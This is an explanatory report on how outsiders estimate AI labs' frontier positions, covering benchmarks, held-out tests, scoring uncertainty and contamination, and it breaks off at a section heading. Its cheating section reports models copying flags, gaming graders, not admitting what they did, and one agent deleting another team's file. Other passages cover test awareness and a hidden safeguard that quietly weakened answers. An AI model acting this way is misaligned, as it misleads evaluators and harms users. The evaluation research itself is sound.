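# Leaderboards and private evaluation: how well outsiders can estimate a lab's position at the AI frontier

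## What "position at the frontier" means and what outsiders can see

According to tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, its 2026 model V4 Pro was about as capable as two-month-old US models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and found it about as capable as an eight-month-old US model.

Both figures are estimates of a lab's position at the AI frontier. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a lab's position is where its best model stands relative to that set. A "lab" is a company that develops such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western labs, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among their Chinese competitors. Most frontier models are closed, which means customers can send text to the developer's servers and receive answers but cannot obtain the model itself, the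 billions of numerical parameters produced by training. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, publish those parameters for anyone to download. Outsiders can judge a closed model's position only from its answers and whatever the developer publishes about it.

### Rank, score or lag

A position can be a rank, a score or a lag, and these can give different impressions of the same lab. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into a single number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at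 55. Readers who saw only the ranks would not know that one point separated first place from second. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. Google was therefore sixth among models, third among labs, and eight points behind the leader.

A lag expresses the gap as the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and another lab or country reaching it. For example, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months.

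To convert a score gap into a time lag, you need to know how fast frontier scores are rising. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6% short of American ones in June 2026, the smallest gap it had recorded, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind in a 2026 report, published in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Both estimates can be right, because a 6% gap amounts to a few weeks if frontier scores have been climbing steeply and to much longer if they have been nearly flat.

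### Which field, and which models

The answer also changes with the field. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, which put Z.ai about four months behind in that field, compared with about six overall. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tested GLM-5.2, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports separate results for two kinds of cybersecurity test. On 70 short tasks testing individual skills, such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack of dozens of steps by itself, its closest match was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

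Labs can have lasting strengths, too. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that Anthropic's models have done better at programming and worse at mathematics than expected from their general scores, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing. The general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Scores for single fields are relative to the ECI. In an example from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does mathematics as well as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

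A lab's position also depends on whether unreleased models count. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts the company's progress and includes models it had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that there were three of these, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The "released frontier", which counts only models the public can use, was therefore some way behind the real one, and outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. The lag between two labs' released models equals the true lag only if both labs are holding back about the same amount of progress.

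Even whether a model has been released can be unclear. Artificial Analysis named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model in October while noting that Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence behind these estimates ranges from what a lab prints about itself to what an outsider sees from inside the building.

Reported scores, the benchmark results that developers publish for their own models, are the easiest kind to find. The developer runs the model, picks the benchmarks and decides which results to publish, though the questions are often public. The scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of other testers. The developer's freedom is mostly in choosing which benchmarks to report, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker on several benchmarks that DeepSeek's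 report did not include.

A public leaderboard ranks models from many labs. Developers supply the models and the operator controls what appears on the leaderboard, but the questions can come from almost anywhere. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, visitors type their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. Some operators also include results from other sources. Epoch AI publishes results from its own tests together with results from official leaderboards and other primary sources, so readers have to check where each number came from.

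In an independent run, someone other than the developer tests the model on a benchmark. The questions are usually public, and the tester decides what to publish. But the developer of a closed model still operates it and can change or withdraw it, while the tester pays for access like any other customer. Testers can run open-weight models themselves, as CAISI did with V4 Pro on cloud hardware, and a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as the tester keeps it.

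A held-out test is a benchmark whose questions the tester keeps from the public and from developers. The tester also controls the publication of results, so the developer of a closed model controls only the model. Keeping the questions private helps avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, if a benchmark reuses problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, a model trained on web pages from 2025 may have read the solutions, and its score then partly measures memory. Artificial Analysis has moved a long way towards held-out tests, and 60% of its October index rests on private questions or held-out answers. But some tests are more secret than others. The ARC Prize Foundation, which writes abstract puzzles for AI models, calls one of its sets "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen the tasks. Anyone who tests a closed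 model also has to send the questions to a server that runs it.

Inside access is permission to see a lab's unreleased models, data or staff. The evaluator can ask its own questions, within the agreement, but the lab controls the models and has a large say in what is published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding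 evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### Two meanings of "private evaluation"

The phrase "private evaluation" is confusing because people use it for both held-out tests and inside access, which keep different things secret from different people. In a held-out test, the evaluator hides the questions from the lab. Artificial Analysis can run such a test on a model that anyone can rent. With inside access, the lab hides models or data from the public but lets an evaluator see them by agreement. That evaluator can use public questions to test a model the lab hasn't disclosed.

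For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's new model against US models on public and private benchmarks. They ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers could not have repeated this, because the public versions of those models have the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes therefore measured a gap in capability, which is probably wider than the gap a would-be attacker with a normal account would notice.

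### How to read a score

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different results. The cause is often the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps on a task, such as opening files and running code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone makes up to an 11% difference for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to a 15% difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

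Another cause is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Many leaderboards show this setting in brackets, as in "GPT-6 Astra (max)". Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* has separate entries for GPT-6 Astra at "low" and with no reasoning. If one lab's model is tested at "max" and another lab's at "low", the difference in their scores reflects the settings more than the labs.

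Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September 2026 for this reason. In CAISI's results from that spring, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 91% on it and V4 Pro 90%, a difference of about two questions.

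Is a gap of two questions, or of ten, more than luck? A confidence interval helps to answer this. It is a range around a score that allows for chance, including the chance of which questions ended up in the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a margin of error of about six points, so the range is 71% to 83%. Epoch AI found variation within this range when it ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the benchmark with different prompts and settings. The average scores were between 74% and 80%, and Epoch AI could not tell the differences from chance. The margin is wider when there are fewer tasks. UK AISI and CAISI were less certain of Kimi K3's cyber score than of other models' scores because they had estimated it from one benchmark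 with 41 tasks.

The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, though. Changing the scaffold can move a score by more than the full width of the interval, and a tester who has used only one scaffold can't include that variation in the error bar.

### Who uses these estimates

Governments and their advisers mostly want to know the lag. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of Chinese advances. Four months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) discussed a lag of up to nine months together with US export controls. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, reported both that they lagged behind US models and that their security flaws and censorship could endanger national security. CNAS wants the Commerce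 Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, which leaves little time for careful testing. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to repair their systems before attackers can download similar abilities without the safeguards.

Safety commitments depend on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whatever its developer's rank, since a lab in fifth place can cross a danger threshold too. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on frontier safety. Many such promises have an if-then form: if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that these promises rely on accurate evaluations. Developers name the capabilities in advance, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025),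 a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One of the tests it describes has novices attempt a simulation of steps towards a biological weapon, with and without a model's help. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk. Saturated tests can't establish that limit, because a near-perfect score shows only that the model's limit lies somewhere above the test.

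Businesses use the same numbers, along with price and speed, to choose a supplier. A model some months behind the frontier may suit them. On one of UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 at an estimated $46 a run, compared with roughly $85 for Opus.

Forecasters care more about how the frontier moves than about who is on it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts models' Chatbot Arena ratings from their release dates, then uses those ratings to predict scores on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best ECI score at each date, whichever lab holds it, and finds that its growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

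## How independent analysts test a model they can only rent

For its spring 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also tested closed US models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark that CAISI built from challenges on an Arizona State University platform. In each challenge, the model has to exploit or examine a piece of software to find a secret string, called the flag. The score depends on GPT-5.5's hacking ability and on a series of decisions by the tester, each of which could have changed the result.

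### Version and effort setting

The tester first picks a model from the developer's list, but the same name may not always refer to the same model. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures*, a post on a testing vendor's blog, warns that providers change what runs under a stable name, so a score from May can fail to reproduce in July. Some developers help by offering fixed, dated versions. The "0613" in gpt-4-0613, which Epoch AI has tested, marks such a version.

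Analysts also have to choose an effort setting. CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at "max". Each developer chooses its own labels, so nothing guarantees that "xhigh" from one company means as much reasoning as "max" from another. For its ECI, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings and providers it has results for. This is a sensible way to find the most a model can do, but it slightly favours models with many results, since a model with scores at five settings has had five chances to score high by luck.

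The effort setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, one host never received the setting, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester who had run only the highest level would have published a score that was too low without noticing the problem.

Testers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 0.6 for reasoning models unless the lab recommends something else, while Epoch AI keeps each developer's default.

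### Scaffold, budget and time limit

For the hacking tasks, CAISI used a simple scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with the testing software Inspect. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats the cycle. CAISI limited each attempt to 1 million "weighted tokens" (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). An attempt fails if it reaches that limit before finding the flag.

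A tight budget lowers scores, most of all for models that need many steps. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed only half as many tokens. It notes that its scores there tend to be lower than other testers', which it thinks is probably due to the budget, the scaffold and the standing instructions to the model. Since CAISI kept budgets and scaffolds the same for every model, its comparisons between models are less affected than the scores themselves.

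Artificial Analysis limits the number of turns a model gets, where a turn is one action and its result. Models get up to 500 turns for each task in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, and 50 in AutomationBench-AA, where they operate business software. AA-Briefcase also has a time limit, and any single command stops after 20 minutes.

The software around a model can raise its benchmark score more than switching to a newer model does. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when it worked alone and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which hands out parts of the job to subagents. The older GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. The change of mode added 3.1 points, almost four times the 0.8-point gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Anyone who compared Sol in ultra mode with GPT-5.5 alone would have credited the new model with a gain that came mostly from the software.

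Epoch AI sees two defensible policies for choosing a scaffold. Testers can use a standard one, which is usually good enough for comparing models, or a leading product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which they need to find the most that a model can do. Tuning the scaffold separately for each model makes the results harder to compare, but a standard scaffold probably understates the abilities of models that work best with their developer's own tools.

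Even the interface used to send requests affects a model's score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its Responses interface. The Chinese lab MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. Epoch AI lists the older Chat Completions interface for its tests of OpenAI models, which may lower their scores slightly.

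### Repeats and grading

Models often give different answers to the same question, so testers repeat the question and average the results. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each of 40 hard physics problems but only one at each of the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA. It usually reports pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. For another benchmark it uses pass^5, which counts a task only if all five attempts succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score 80% on the first measure and about 33% on the second.

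CTF-Archive-Diamond is easy to grade because the model either submits the right flag or doesn't. With multiple-choice questions, a program has to extract the answer from the model's text, and it can fail to find it. The older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to state its answer in the required form.

Evaluators usually have another model judge essays and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis checks AA-Briefcase submissions with a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any favouritism judges show towards models from their own family. A single judge decides each check, and it is the same judge for every submission, so that all models face the same standard. A panel can lower the risk of favouritism but not remove it, because the companies that develop the judges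 also develop the leading models being tested.

When a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times. It manually reviews requests that still fail and withholds results distorted by persistent failures.

### Checking the set-up

Testers check their configuration by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and matched DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond.

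Epoch AI could usually reproduce the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025, but there were exceptions. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI believes the two used different settings, but the cause is hard to trace because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

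A match on GPQA-Diamond is good evidence that the model is running correctly and answering plain questions as expected. It is weak evidence that the scaffold works, because the questions require no tools. CAISI could have matched DeepSeek's figure exactly and still had a fault in the software for its hacking tasks.

### What a closed model hides

With a rented model, the developer can come between the question and the answer.

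An unannounced update can raise or lower a model's score. The larger problem is that old and new scores under one name may come from different models. Such an update is hard to prove from scores alone. LayerLens reports two runs of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified that scored 70.6 and 72.8, with very different response times. The scores differ by about 11 tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

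Safeguards usually lower a model's benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that block some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator can let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests or count them as failures. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, most of them in science, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis counted the Opus 4.8 answers, so its score for Fable 5 partly reflected the older model's performance.

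If all tasks counted equally, falling back to Opus on the blocked tasks could have lowered Fable 5's score by at most 8 points, and only if Opus failed all of them and Fable would have solved them all. The real loss was probably much smaller. Counting the blocked tasks as failures would have lowered the score further. The article calls evaluations that include refusals and fallbacks "practical", as opposed to "pure" ones that try to measure Fable 5 alone. The practical score is the better guide for customers, who will meet the same filters, but it is too low for estimating Anthropic's position at the frontier.

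Fable 5 also had a safeguard that testers could not see. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety testing. When the model detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, it would quietly give a weaker answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would limit Fable 5 by means such as altering the prompt, rather than by switching to another model. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on building AI training systems would have got a low score with no indication of the cause. Anthropic's help page now lists frontier AI development among the categories in which filters stop a request or pass it to another model, so at least some of these safeguards are apparently now visible.

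Government institutes can sometimes get the safeguards removed, as in the Kimi K3 comparison and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Comparing an institute's score for one lab's model with a commercial tester's score for another's therefore gives the first lab an unfair advantage.

Finally, if a developer kept the private questions sent to its server and trained on them, its later models could score well enough to look better than they are. The developer's own service is the natural reference for how the model should perform, but Epoch AI notes that it often guarantees less data security than other hosts. Testers with private questions may therefore prefer another host, if there is one.

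Other hosts introduce errors too. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts, it got cut-off answers, refused connections and lower output limits than advertised. These faults lower scores, and they were worse for a newer model than for an established one. A model's first independent scores are therefore the most likely to be too low, and people use those scores to judge who has just taken the lead.

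### How much of a gap is chance

Even when nothing has gone wrong in the run, chance remains. For GPT-5.5's 71% on 285 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/285) ≈ 0.053

or about five points, which puts the range at 66% to 76%. In the same tests Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, so there's no real doubt about which of the two did better at hacking.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 81% and Opus 4.6 79%. With 500 tasks, each score has a margin of about 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between them is larger, because both scores could be off:

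1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/500) ≈ 0.050

GPT-5.5's lead is therefore 2 points, give or take 5. Opus 4.6 could be up to 3 points better, or GPT-5.5 up to 7 points better, so the scores don't show which model is better.

This calculation treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. In fact they attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Comparing them task by task takes advantage of that. Tasks that both models solved, or that both failed, cannot favour either one, so only the rest count. If GPT-5.5 alone solved *b* tasks and Opus alone solved *c*, out of *n*, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its margin is roughly

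1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

A two-point lead on 500 tasks means that *b* is 10 more than *c*. The margin depends on how many tasks the models disagreed about. These are invented examples:

| Solved only by GPT-5.5 | Solved only by Opus 4.6 | Lead and margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 75 | 2 ± 5.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 2 ± 2.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 ± 1.7 |

The top row is about what you'd expect if one model's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, and its margin is the same as before. The lead is larger than its margin only in the bottom row, where the models disagree on just 20 tasks.

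To do this, readers need the result for every task, but most published tables contain only totals. For most of the benchmarks it runs itself, however, Epoch AI publishes logs that show how it scored each answer.

Repeating a test only modestly reduces the uncertainty in a model's score. A model that scores 55% on one run of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 3.5 points (a standard error is about half the 95% margin). After 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI still reported a standard error of 3 points. Repeated runs average out the model's own inconsistency, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from using the same 198 questions each time.

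### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing it. In 2025, CAISI searched the records of its own tests for such cases and described two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. GPT-5, for instance, downloaded a write-up of a hacking challenge and copied the flag. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic check without doing the intended work. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until the server stopped responding.

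Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 programming tasks by writing code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the problem, which raised its score by one percentage point. Cheating was much more common in a later study for the security company Dreadnode, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which examined attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating multiplied some models' scores by as much as five, so a ranking by passes could place a model that cheats often above one that is better at hacking. Prompts that forbade cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest wording, but they made four models cheat more.

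UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined attempted to cheat. According to the Chinese outlet 智东西, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these attempts may have failed. UK AISI regards the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the models could not replace monitoring because they did not reliably admit what they had done.

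In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison across more labs in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

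The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. You also can't use the rates to work out how much to subtract from a model's score on another benchmark, because that depends on whether the benchmark has loopholes and whether the tester catches the model using them. The rates do suggest that unchecked scores overstate the abilities of some labs' models much more than others'.

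### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

An evaluator that catches a model cheating can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. METR (2026) tried all three on GPT-5.6 Sol when estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure (METR's usual rule), more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when METR excluded the cheated runs. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

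Each rule has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits a model with a skill it never showed. Throwing the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Counting cheating as failure is nevertheless the most common choice, and it makes sense for anyone who wants to know what a model can be relied on to do. In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives zero for any task in which the model breaks a rule, however much of the work it has completed. UK AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results to check that cheating hasn't inflated them, but it worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time for this. Closing the loopholes is better still. A new version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark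 on which GPT-4o flooded the server, blocks several such tricks.

### Test awareness

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. In principle, this could distort a score in either direction. A model that detects a test may try to fool the grader, which raises its score, or hold back and appear weaker than it is. It may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make a low cheating rate partly an effect of the test. METR also worries that if future models misbehave much less often, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection. METR did not estimate how much awareness had affected Sol's results, and no margin of error for a benchmark score includes this effect.

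## Developers' reported scores and tests with secret questions

The first detailed numbers for a new model usually come from its developer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the July 16 post announcing the model, has a table of 35 benchmark results for K3 and five rivals. K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The table could mislead readers about Moonshot's position even if every number is accurate, because of the benchmarks, settings or rivals used, or because of contamination.

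### Choice of benchmarks

The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that 24 of the 35 results come from vision tests or from agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. K3's record against its rivals differs a lot between fields:

| Field | Results | K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 | K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 ahead of Fable 5 |
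|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agents | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

K3 leads Sol on 19 of the 35 results, or 54%. If each field counted equally, the figure would be 46%, so whether K3 beats Sol "on most tests" depends on how many tests from each field Moonshot included. Counting wins also ignores their size. Five of K3's leads are smaller than one point, and on one office benchmark the scores are 63.3 and 63.2. Five benchmarks appear twice, with and without tools, so there are only 30 distinct tests. Moonshot wrote three of these, but they don't obviously favour K3, which beat Sol on only one.

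The table has no dedicated test of cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published cybersecurity results. On 41 tasks that involve attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. On a simulated company network, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. scaling01 reports that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in Epoch AI's early results on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark.

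Moonshot acknowledged in its post that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol overall, but described it as competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Sol at optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) repeated the comparison without limiting it to kernels, which made it a claim about the whole model.

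Moonshot later published a longer, 45-row table in the model's technical description, *Kimi K3*. The table fills some gaps, not always to K3's advantage. K3 has the highest score on a test of reading long documents but scores 23.4 on a set of hard physics problems, where Sol scores 32.3. The table still has no dedicated cybersecurity benchmark. Some earlier scores also changed. K3's score on Toolathlon, an agent test, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, which moved it from behind both Opus 4.8 and Sol to ahead of both.

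### Settings and rivals

On six of the eight coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own scaffold, Kimi Code. Rival models ran in other scaffolds, and many of their scores came from other organisations' leaderboards. This could have favoured K3, but in the two cases where Moonshot gives a second score, changing the scaffold made little difference to K3's result. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a scaffold from outside the company. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code.

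Refusals probably mattered more. Moonshot's coding benchmark has 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, and Sol's safeguards refused ten. Sol scored 64.8 and K3 scored 72.9. If the refused tasks counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70, so the refusals alone could account for K3's lead. Fable 5 had a similar problem on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, where it scored 35 and K3 scored 42. A weaker model replaced Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot AI acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score.

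The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Sometimes nobody outside the lab can recreate the settings. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own run, well below the result OpenAI had reported. A commenter in the online discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggested that OpenAI may have used extra computing power, tools or majority voting, and doubted that the public could get the higher performance from the model.

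How good a model's scores look depends on which rivals the developer includes. Moonshot's launch table for K3 has no Google model. The omission probably did not make K3 look much better overall, since scaling01 found Google already behind the best Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index, but Google could still have led in particular rows. Moonshot compared an earlier model, K2.6, with Claude Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.7, according to *Kimi K2.6 Benchmark Results vs GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and K2.5*, a post on a developers' site. Opus 4.7 may have come out too late to include, though Moonshot did include Sol in K3's table when Sol was only a week old.

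Developers also can't test rival models they have no access to. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it was missing from Moonshot's table. CAISI had access, and Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome tasks, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard contamination is to avoid. Its 500 problems come from public Python projects, so the original fixes are public too. In February 2026, OpenAI presented evidence in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that leading models had seen some of these problems during training.

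OpenAI tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the correct fix for each problem. It gave GPT-5 the fix and 15 turns to question each model, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a problem and its fix from only the problem's identification number.

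These examples prove exposure but don't show how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI gives some evidence that exposure affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the option from a later version of the software.

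OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged 59.4% of them flawed, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

The Decoder, a technology site, saw a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated benchmark can make a leading lab's rivals look better than they are. However, OpenAI's evidence also implicates its own model. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others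 let incomplete work pass. Leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use, and CAISI included it in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, along with a private programming test. But it is now weak evidence for ranking the leading labs, because a gap of a few points could come from better programming, more memorization or luck with the flawed tests.

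### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

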